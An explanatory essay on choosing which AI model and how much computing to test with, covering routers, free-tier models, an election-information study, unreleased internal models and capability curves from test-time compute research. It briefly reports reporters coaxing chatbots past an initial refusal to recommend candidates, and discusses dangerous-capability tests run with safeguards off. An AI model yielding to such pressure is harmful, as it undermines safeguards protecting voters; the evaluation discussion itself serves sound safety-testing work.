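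A router is software that chooses which model answers each request. Suppose a product receives 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones. Its small model answers 95% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones correctly, while its large model answers 97% and 80% correctly but costs 20 times as much per question. The router sends all the easy questions to the small model, along with 80 hard ones that it wrongly classifies as easy. It sends the other 120 hard questions to the large model.

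| Who answers (invented numbers) | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Cost, in small-model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 820 | 1,000 |
| Router | 880 | 3,280 |
| Large model only | 936 | 20,000 |

The router gains about half of the extra accuracy for about a sixth of the large model's cost. It falls short of the large model on questions that look easy but aren't. A tester who sends questions to a product that uses a router measures a mixture of two models, and can't separate their results unless the company reveals which model answered each question. A router may also choose a model based partly on the user's plan.

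A quick answer doesn't prove that the model is weak. A small model can draft several tokens ahead for a large model to check, which saves time without changing the quality of the answers. Companies can also start displaying an answer earlier. GPT-6 Instant begins answering questions that need a web search 44% sooner than its predecessor. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* points out that this figure measures when the response begins, not when the task is finished.

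### How the gap depends on the test

Anthropic's results for the Claude 5.5 family show how much the loss varies between tasks. The scores below come from Webmasto and, for cyber operations, from Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

| Benchmark | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 (programming) | 46.4% | 52.1% | 5.7 |
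| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.4% | 64.5% | 7.1 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 72.4% | 83.9% | 11.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 39.2% | 70.6% | 31.4 |
| Multi-stage cyber operations | 3.3% | 46.1% | 42.8 |

OSWorld is the easiest of these tests for both models, and Haiku is a usable but weaker substitute for Sonnet on it. On the cyber operations, a pre-release version of Haiku completed about one challenge in 30, while Sonnet completed nearly half and the larger Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%. Anyone who tested only Haiku would conclude that AI can hardly carry out such operations.

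Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Humanity's Last Exam is very hard, yet the gap on it is small. The tools probably help, since a model that can look things up needs to remember less. Length is another likely factor. Suppose a small model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and a large one 99%, and a single mistake ruins the result. They are four points apart on a one-step task, but on a 50-step task the small model succeeds 8% of the time and the large one 61%. Real models notice and repair some mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker, but it explains why a short quiz can make two models look nearly equal when they differ greatly as agents.

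The previous Haiku, Haiku 4.5, scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic described it as one of the world's best coding models on that basis, but it scored zero on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its successor scored 39.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 about a year later, so results from a small model also go out of date quickly.

Other results favour the small models. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis tested the GPT-5.6 family on an index of three coding benchmarks, with every model at maximum effort. Sol scored 80, the mid-priced Terra 77 and Luna 75, and Luna cost about 80% less per task than Sol. OpenAI reported that Terra and Luna also beat Claude Fable 5, a far more expensive rival, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields. Small models also catch up with older large ones. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, reported that the model coded about as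 well as Sonnet 4, which had been state of the art five months earlier, at a third of the cost.

So a tester can't infer a model's ability from its price, or assume that a small model is always far behind. But Luna's favourable results come from running it at maximum effort and, on the coding index, with specialised coding software, so they don't represent what someone gets by typing a question into free ChatGPT.

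### What free users get, and how few people pay

About 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute transaction data reported in Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). The number had grown by about 10% in a year. It excludes the many people whose employer or university pays. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers, roughly 4% of the 1.2 billion weekly users it counted in October. Some subscribers still get the small model, because the cheap Go plan runs on Luna.

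The models that free ChatGPT users get have changed repeatedly. Until December 2025, a router sent some of their harder questions to a reasoning model. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports that OpenAI then removed the router for free and Go users, so GPT-5.2 Instant answered everything unless the user chose the Thinking model. In the first half of 2026, free users could send the default model ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a weaker one. OpenAI later lifted the limit on text chats and made GPT-5.6 Luna the default. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT enables unlimited chats on free accounts and upgrades to newer models* describes Luna as the equivalent of OpenAI's earlier "nano" models. The same update added a Think button for harder questions. GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-5.6 Luna as the default in October.

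Google made a similar change that month. Free users of its Gemini app could previously choose from three models, including Pro, which Google designed for advanced reasoning. Since 9 October they have had only Flash-Lite, Google's most cost-effective model, according to Engadget's *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9*. Subscribers to the $5 plan also lost access to Pro. Anthropic lets free users select Haiku 5.5.

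The interface a person uses to reach a model can matter as much as their subscription plan. In April 2026, the programmer and writer Simon Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its text chat. Willison (2026) asked the voice mode for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, and got April 2024, which fits the generation of GPT-4o, a model released that year. Models sometimes get their own cutoff wrong, so this is weaker evidence than a statement from OpenAI would be. Many people would expect the voice mode to be the most advanced version, so they could easily mistake a video of it failing at a simple question for evidence about the best AI of 2026.

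### Whether public opinion rests on weak models

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reported in 2023 that almost every hand went up when he asked audiences who had used the free version of ChatGPT, but almost none did when he asked about GPT-4, then the strongest model OpenAI sold. Willison (2023) quotes his conclusion that OpenAI's decision to give away the "bad" AI was causing people to miss why a minority found the technology so important.

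Matt Shumer took the argument further in his February 2026 essay "Something Big Is Happening". It had 65 million views within days, according to the reply *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. Shumer compared judging AI by free ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone, and wrote that the free version was "over a year behind" what paying users had.

Two months later Andrej Karpathy, who formerly worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, described a growing gap in how people understand AI. According to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, he wrote that many people had let a single session with free ChatGPT define their view of it. Willison quotes him adding that progress had also been uneven across tasks. A computer can check whether code works, for example by running tests, and developers can use the results to train the model. Writing is much harder to check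 this way. Coding is also worth more to business customers, so AI companies assign more people to it.

This second part of Karpathy's argument means that paying isn't enough to close the gap. Someone who uses the best subscription for recipes and birthday speeches may notice little improvement, while a programmer with the same subscription can hand over an hour's work on an entire code base. Their accounts of the same model can differ and both be accurate.

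There is good evidence that most people use weak versions, but much less that this explains their opinions. Mollick's shows of hands measured only use, not what people thought of AI or why. Axios cites a finding by Anthropic that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often, but those users may already have differed from others in skill or occupation. A direct test would give randomly chosen people either the free or the strongest version for a month, set them the same tasks, and compare their opinions before and after. People may also dislike AI for reasons that a better model wouldn't change, such as fear for their jobs. Axios describes a group of "resisters" who understand the technology and want no part of it.

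### The case for the free version

Jared Newman replied to Shumer in Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026). He argued that free versions are fine for many purposes, that people should pay only if they run into specific frustrations, and that they can learn a lot about the state of AI without a subscription. He called the claim that free versions were more than a year behind "provably false".

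Newman had a good case in February 2026, when free users of ChatGPT could still select the Thinking model and free users of Gemini could still choose Pro, though with limits. Since October, free Gemini users have had only the weakest of their three former options, so people following the same advice would now learn less about the frontier. A single figure for how far free versions lag is also doubtful. According to Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 was about five months behind in coding, but the lag on other tasks could be much shorter or longer.

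The free version may be all a person needs for common tasks. If a small and a large model both convert a recipe correctly 99 times out of 100, the large one's advantage in advanced mathematics is irrelevant to the cook. Michigan Public interviewed a subscriber to two services who still believes free AI is good enough for most people. Users can't easily check this opinion, because someone who has never tried the stronger model can't tell which of their failed requests it would have handled.

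The people who urge others to pay may also have something to gain. Shumer runs the company behind HyperWrite, an AI writing assistant, and would benefit from greater enthusiasm for AI products. AI companies want subscribers. This is a reason to check their claims against test results, which support part of what Shumer wrote. Large models do outperform small ones, by an enormous margin on some agentic tasks, but the results don't show that every user needs a large model.

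The strongest reason to test a free product is that many people rely on it. If hundreds of millions of people ask a chatbot about their medicines, its error rate matters even if a better model would have done better. A company can't fairly respond to evidence of harm from its free product by pointing to the expensive one. Some academic papers make the opposite mistake and present an outdated model's results as a limit on what AI can do.

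### A test of chatbots on voting questions

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, tested seven AI products on real voters' questions about voting rules, candidates and likely winners. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October, the researchers had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

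NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated in October. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. For example, when a user asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

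On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. The average of 13.9% therefore doesn't describe any particular product, and Claude's result can't be the limit of what AI can do with such questions, because ChatGPT made far fewer errors.

Anthropic objected that part of the study tested Claude through the API, which lets a developer's program send questions straight to a model. It said that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. This could matter a great deal, because a consumer app can add instructions, web search or links to official election sites that a plain API request lacks. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's responses through the API and the website and found them comparable.

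Meta had raised a similar objection in 2024 to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, in which experts rated several models' answers about voting and found about half of them inaccurate. Meta called the results meaningless because the testers had used the API. An API test is useful evidence about the services that developers build on the API, but applying its results to the consumer app requires evidence that the two give similar answers.

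The nonprofit's comparison of the API and the website is the right kind of test, and it counts against Anthropic's explanation, though how strongly depends on how many questions it used. If Claude's true error rate were 33% through the API and 23% on the website, a test would need about 310 separate questions through each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking both interfaces the same questions on the same day could reduce that number. The researchers would also need to use the plan and settings that ordinary voters have, and repeat the comparison when those change. Microsoft said it had already improved how Copilot responds to election questions.

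A smaller test by NPR shows why prompts matter when testing a product. Its reporters played three voters with different politics and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, every chatbot except Gemini gave one after two or three prompts. A benchmark with one question per conversation would have missed this, even with the right model.

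### Models that outsiders can't test

At the other extreme, the strongest models may be ones that nobody outside the company that built them can use. In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report described "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release. The model brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the earlier step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

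Some models are neither fully public nor secret. In September OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In early October only governments and trusted partners could use Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Safeguards also make a public model less capable in practice than its developer's tests indicate. Anthropic switched safeguards off to measure Haiku 5.5's offensive abilities, so those scores don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can do, as Help Net Security notes.

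On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about the safety of their companies' strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones, according to the summary in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Some employees thought future frontier models should perhaps stay inside the companies, which would make this gap permanent.

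Finished work is the best evidence outsiders have about such models. According to the Axios report, as Daily Sabah summarises it, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with a Claude model that the company had not released. One of OpenAI's internal models helped to prove hundreds of other mathematical results. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof the day after it came out (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The results therefore set a minimum for what the best AI could do, at least with a skilled person directing it. They don't show how many attempts failed, how much computing the successes took or how much the person contributed.

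Company risk reports and leaks add weaker evidence. A developer knows its model well, but it chooses which results to publish, and "noticeable improvement" isn't a score. Anonymous employees may reveal what a company would rather keep quiet, but those who speak to reporters may not be typical, and "far more capable" could mean a large advance in mathematics but a small one in office work. Waiting for the next release doesn't solve the problem, since a model like Model 2 may never be released. The best public model's score is therefore a minimum for the frontier as a whole, and outsiders have no comparable way to set a maximum.

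A company could let an outside evaluator run a fixed set of tests on its strongest internal model every few months and publish the scores with the configuration used. Outsiders could then see how far that model is ahead of the public ones without getting access to a dangerous system.

### A rule for choosing the model

The tester should choose the strongest model that the people in question could use, in the form in which they would use it. For the five questions, this works out as follows:

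1. What can the best AI do now? Test the strongest model you can get from each leading developer, because no single model is best at everything. Add any results from unreleased models that outsiders can check. State the conclusion as a minimum if you have no access to those models.
2. What does an ordinary user get? Test the default model through the app or website, on the plan that most of the relevant people have. Use the API only after showing that it gives similar answers. Test voice separately if people use it.
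3. What does a given sum buy? Include small models at several effort settings, and combinations as well as single models. Anthropic recommends letting a stronger model such as Opus plan the work and hand simple parts to Haiku, which may be better value than either alone.
4. What could a well-funded misuser achieve? Start with the strongest model such a person could buy, download or gain access to by deception. A small model's failure is no reassurance here, as the jump from 3.3% to 67.6% within the Claude 5.5 family shows.
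5. How fast is the limit moving? Decide in advance whether unreleased models count, then take the strongest eligible model at each date. Keep free and small models in a separate series.

Testers often can't afford to run an expensive model on every task. If they only want to know whether AI can do certain tasks, they can start with a cheap model and run the expensive one on the tasks the cheap one fails. Suppose Haiku solves 40 of 100 tasks and Opus then solves 35 of the remaining 60. AI can do at least 75 of the 100, provided the successes are valid. Testers shouldn't treat 75 as Opus's score or compare it with another model's result on the full set, because Opus might have failed some of the tasks that Haiku solved.

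## Choosing how much computing the model may use

A model's score also depends on how much computation it may use on each task. Researchers call this test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train the model, and often measure it in tokens. A low limit keeps a test cheap but can hide what the model can do, as the Heron example showed.

### The capability curve

A capability curve shows a model's score at every budget up to the largest one tested. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it from the records of individual runs. For run i, s(i) is 1 if the model ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and κ(i) is the number of tokens it had used when it first did so. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is

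S(i, t) = s(i) if κ(i) ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ S(i, t).

Suppose we run a model four times. Three runs reach a correct answer, after 500,000, 2 million and 8 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The model then scores 25% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% with 5 million and 75% with 10 million.

The formula also saves money, because one set of long runs gives the score at every smaller budget. It assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. A model told that it has few tokens left might submit an answer sooner, so the formula can slightly underestimate scores at small budgets.

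If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. This is the main practical conclusion of *More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of McFadyen's team works.

### How much larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though no benchmark covered all 12 models. Each model was run five times per task under each set of rules.

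The experiments differed from ordinary testing in three ways. Budgets rose to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run on the five main benchmarks, and to as much as 100 million on the cyber tests. When a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary it had written, so it could continue past the amount of text it can read at once. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, although a run ended early if a second model judged that three answers in a row meant the same thing.

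Runs on the five main benchmarks used two kinds of feedback. In half of the runs, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it was told whether the answer was right or how many points it had earned, and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer.

The table shows scores at the top of the usual range of published budgets and at the raised limit, each averaged over the models and both kinds of feedback. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and HealthBench scores answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors.

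| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

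The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two limits. By this measure, TerminalBench gains almost as much as FrontierMath. Its total gain looks negligible because its limit rose by only 37%. HealthBench, by contrast, gained almost nothing even though its limit rose 625-fold.

The two big gains are uncertain because their margins of error are nearly as large as the gains, at ±11.0 points for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure is also based on only 12 public problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

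AISI's blog post reports a much larger improvement for software: raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This doesn't contradict the table, because the table starts from the top of the range of budgets used in published tests, while the blog post starts near the bottom. For TerminalBench, that range was roughly 1 to 7.3 million tokens, which McFadyen and colleagues converted from time limits. For SWE-Bench Pro, it was 473,000 to 16 million.

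For TerminalBench, the lower starting point is probably closer to common practice, because the 7.3 million corresponds to the longest time limit for any task, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. The blog post is unclear about whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. From a score of 50%, the first would lead to 75% and the second to 62.5%.

AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The limit therefore also changes estimates of time horizons and how fast they double. One of the cyber tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks, models solved about 8% only after using 10 million tokens or more.

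### What newer models do with a large budget

A newer model can have a higher curve because it has greater reach, reliability or efficiency, which McFadyen and colleagues measure separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which rules out most lucky successes. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

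Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis. The Last Ones was left out because it is a single task. Between the oldest and the newest model, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the short cyber tasks and 25 on TerminalBench, but only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

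Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks, by very different amounts. The newest model needed about a fifth fewer tokens than the oldest on SWE-Bench Pro and about three quarters fewer on the cyber tasks, while FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam showed no clear change. The results were broadly similar when the comparison included only tasks that every model could solve. This check matters because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens and could make those models look less efficient.

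Newer models therefore score higher mostly because of gains in reach and reliability, which tests with small computing budgets tend to miss. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the test.

### Brown's case for plotting score against cost

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety. He proposed replacing them with curves that plot performance against compute.

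In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) bases his argument partly on games. He recalls that his group's poker program lost to four professionals in 2015, and that a program that did much more planning during play won the rematch two years later. The Go program AlphaGo Zero also needed to search through possible moves during the game to reach superhuman strength. Language models have since begun to work longer on problems too. According to Brown, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and the company's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and scaffolds now keep models working for days or weeks.

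Brown's lecture uses GPT-5.5, the successor to GPT-5.4, as its current example. Invented numbers for an older and a newer model illustrate what goes wrong when a company reports only one score for each.

| Spending per task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 51% |
| $10 | 56% | 64% |
| $100 | 58% | 75% |

The new model scores one point higher than the old one at $1 per task, and 17 points higher at $100. A company can exaggerate its progress by comparing the new model at $100 with the old one at $1 and reporting a gain of 25 points. The full curves of score against spending also show that the new model beats the old one's best score for a tenth of the money, which no single pair of scores would reveal.

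A curve of scores against computing needs a unit for the computing. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) recommends different units for different readers. Researchers who compare models over time should avoid dollars, since prices fall and large companies get discounts. Buyers should use dollars, because they are trying to save money. Token counts serve buyers poorly, since an input token costs 20 times as much with GPT-6 Sol as with GPT-6 Luna. Reporting both tokens and dollars, with the date of the prices, serves both groups.

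### Budgets for safety tests

The budget matters most when a company tests whether its model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Brown says that such tests typically cost less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million running a model. Even some of the most generous tests on record had cost limits below $100. McFadyen and colleagues' survey of published test setups lists limits of $60 and about $80 for two sets of AISI's cyber tests, which allowed up to 50 and 100 million tokens.

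No tester can spend $10 million on every task, so Brown suggests using cheaper runs to project how the success rate rises with spending. Suppose a model completes 20% of dangerous tasks at $100, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 8 percentage points. Going from $100 to $10 million takes five such increases, so a straight line predicts 60%. If the curve levels off after two, the model completes only 36%. Testers couldn't tell from the cheap runs alone whether the model would cross a 50% threshold. AISI is also trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and lists this as an open question. Brown accepts that the only way to be certain about systems that work for months is to run them for months.

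Like Epoch AI, Brown sees expensive tests as an early warning of what will soon be affordable. He suggests an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. A ten-thousandfold fall in one year is a very strong assumption, but expensive tests are still a useful warning if prices fall much more slowly.

AI companies may disclose little about the computing budget behind a test result. In Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's model does much more work on each problem than in its ordinary mode, so readers need to know how much. For Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that Google's announcement implied one submission per question but gave no limit on tokens, turns, time or cost. A safety test of Gemini 3 in its ordinary mode couldn't establish that the model stays below a danger threshold in Deep Think. Google would have to test that mode too, or give good reasons for thinking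 that the extra computing makes no difference.

Google's practice is common. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources, including papers, company reports and leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost limit. Nearly half didn't state how many answers the model could submit.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's code of practice requires developers who sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model, and lists adapting test-time compute as an example. The institute also found that developers reported flexible token limits in cyber tests, and results over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* says risk assessment should cover the computing resources that developers can reasonably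 foresee being available when the model is in use. It also names test-time compute as one possible trigger for lighter tests between full assessments.

These provisions give regulators grounds to ask why a company stopped at $100, but leave the company to justify an amount. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies may comply with the underlying law in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

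Test-time compute also weakens a simpler regulatory tool, the training-compute threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a count that excludes the computing later used to run the model. In GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, Toby Ord warns that such thresholds may become less useful as performance comes to depend more on computing at the time of use.

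### The objection that cost has no limit

Kapoor and colleagues raise a serious objection to larger budgets: a developer can nearly always raise its score by spending more. They cite AlphaCode, a program that writes code for programming competitions, which was counted as solving a problem if one of its ten best answers was correct. Its success rate rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem and over 30% with a million. If leaderboards rank systems by accuracy alone, developers have a strong incentive to spend more and credit the higher score to a better design.

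They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Three published agents used elaborate methods to debug code, explore alternatives or reflect on mistakes. They compared these agents with three very simple methods. The first asked GPT-4 again, up to five times, whenever the code failed the example tests in the problem. The second did the same but made the answers more random each time. The third started with a cheap model and switched to a more expensive one after each failure.

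The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than retrying with rising randomness. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than retrying, and the third cost over 50 times more. Since plain repetition did as well, the evidence didn't show that debugging or reflection had produced the gains. Kapoor and colleagues call retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way of showing progress. But HumanEval problems are easy by current standards, and the team accepted that the elaborate methods might help on harder ones.

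This is a strong argument for controlling for cost when comparing designs, and a capability curve does that by showing the cost of each score. It is a weaker argument against large budgets themselves. An inelegant method still counts when the question is whether AI can find a dangerous software flaw. If finding the flaw takes a thousand attempts, an attacker who can afford them can find it.

Using more computing doesn't always raise the score, either. Kapoor's later project, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), compared four models at lower and higher reasoning effort, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the higher effort did not improve accuracy. A community article on Hugging Face, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), reports this as higher effort reducing accuracy in most runs, which is wrong if three or more of the 21 were ties. The models tested date from 2025, and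 newer ones may make better use of extra reasoning.

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) shows that low effort is a bad way to find out what Claude Opus 5.5 can do. The model analysed data from a particle physics experiment, with three sessions at each effort level. At low effort, no session scored more than 11% of what an expert analysis earned. The averages at medium, high and maximum effort were 36%, 49% and 38%. Maximum effort cost $69 per session, compared with $34 at the default setting, with no clear benefit. However, scores varied too much between sessions to rank the upper three levels. The three sessions at the default setting ranged from 8% to 89%.

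A model's score can also stay the same as effort increases because the test is too easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got the same score at all five effort levels on two software tasks. It already had full marks at the default level, so more effort could not raise its score.

Running a model at low effort can use more tokens per solved task than running it at higher effort. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) calculates this figure by dividing all the tokens a model used, including those in failed runs, by the number of tasks it solved. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. The figure was highest at low effort because the model failed more often at that setting.

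### Curves that don't level off

The obvious way to choose a computing budget is to raise it until the score stops improving, but sometimes the score keeps improving. Researchers at METR expected scores to level off on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, because the models of the time seemed far too weak to benefit from more attempts. joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that scores kept rising as they collected more data.

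On RE-Bench, the score from a single long attempt usually leveled off, but scores kept rising when the model made many separate attempts and kept the best one. This was possible because agents on RE-Bench can usually see their own score as they work. A result like this doesn't carry over to tasks where the model gets no score.

McFadyen and colleagues test whether scores have levelled off by subtracting the score at half the token budget from the score at the full budget, then dividing by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301). This gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget at the end of the curve. They count a gain of less than one point as weak growth. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short cyber tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

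If the curve hasn't levelled off, the tester needs another reason to stop. The METR researchers suggest stopping once the model has cost more than a person would for the same work. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, they note that a person would need a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars, while models spend at most a few dollars per run, so comparing the two at these budgets favours people. This rule suits economic questions but not safety tests, because a state that wants a cyberweapon may be willing to pay more than a programmer's wages.

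Scores that seem to level off can also mislead, because a limit on turns or time may have ended the runs, or the model may be stuck in a way that a better scaffold would fix. Checking why each run ended helps to tell these cases apart. On TerminalBench without feedback, about 34% of runs used up their whole budget, so more tokens could have helped. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% ended because the model kept giving the same answer. More tokens for those runs would probably not help, though a fresh start or different tools might.

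### Repeated attempts and answer checkers

Large computing budgets are often used for repeated attempts, which help only if someone can pick out the right answer. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each of five independent attempts, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance of at least one success, which testers call pass@5, is therefore about 67%.

A user who can't tell which answer is right could pick one of the five at random, which gives a 20% chance of success, the same as a single try. Taking the most common answer instead may help or hurt. If every wrong answer is different, the right one is chosen about 34% of the time (with ties broken at random). If the model makes the same mistake every time it fails, the right answer is chosen only when it appears at least three times in five, which happens about 6% of the time.

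Real models fall between these cases. In an example from Brown's lecture, Google's Minerva model rose from 33.6% to 50.3% on a mathematics benchmark by taking the most common of its sampled answers, but the gains ran out before 100 samples. *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on the lecture, explains that samples from one model tend to repeat the same errors and that the right answer isn't always the most common.

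The 67% figure also assumes that the model has a 20% chance of solving each task. An average score of 20% could instead mean that the model always solves one task in five and never solves the others, in which case five attempts would still give a score of 20%. Testers therefore can't calculate pass@5 from an average score and have to run the attempts.

In practice, most checkers make mistakes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines what happens when unit tests or AI judges accept some wrong answers. For example, a checker might pass every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, and the user might stop at the first answer that passes. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, then on average 20 in 100 answers are right and pass, and 8 are wrong and pass. The final answer is right at most 71% of the time, however many attempts the user allows. If each attempt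 has only a 2% chance of being right, that maximum falls to 17%. Repeated attempts are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where users are most tempted to use them.

In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it wasn't. The team left out multiple-choice questions because a model told that its answer is wrong can go through the other options. Runs without feedback also got credit if any of their answers was correct, although nothing would have shown the model or a user which one that was. When the team counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

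Scores with feedback are realistic for users who can check the model's answers. A programmer can run tests, a mathematician can have Lean check a proof, and an attacker can see whether the break-in worked. A patient asking about chest pain has no such check, so the relevant score is the one for a single final answer.

Dividing a token budget among several runs raises the same problem. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total number of tokens among ten runs instead of using one long run, and counted a question as solved if any run solved it, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, because long mathematics problems need long runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

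### What the 82% in "The Capability Frontier" means

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) claim in the subtitle of *The Capability Frontier* that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, a figure that depends on perfect checkers. Most of the team works at Martian, which develops software for choosing between models. They tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks, and each model answered every question ten times.

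The 82% is the average reduction in errors across the benchmarks, relative to the best single model on each benchmark answering once. The system that achieves it asks all 21 models ten times each, and a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing picks a correct answer whenever there is one among the 210.

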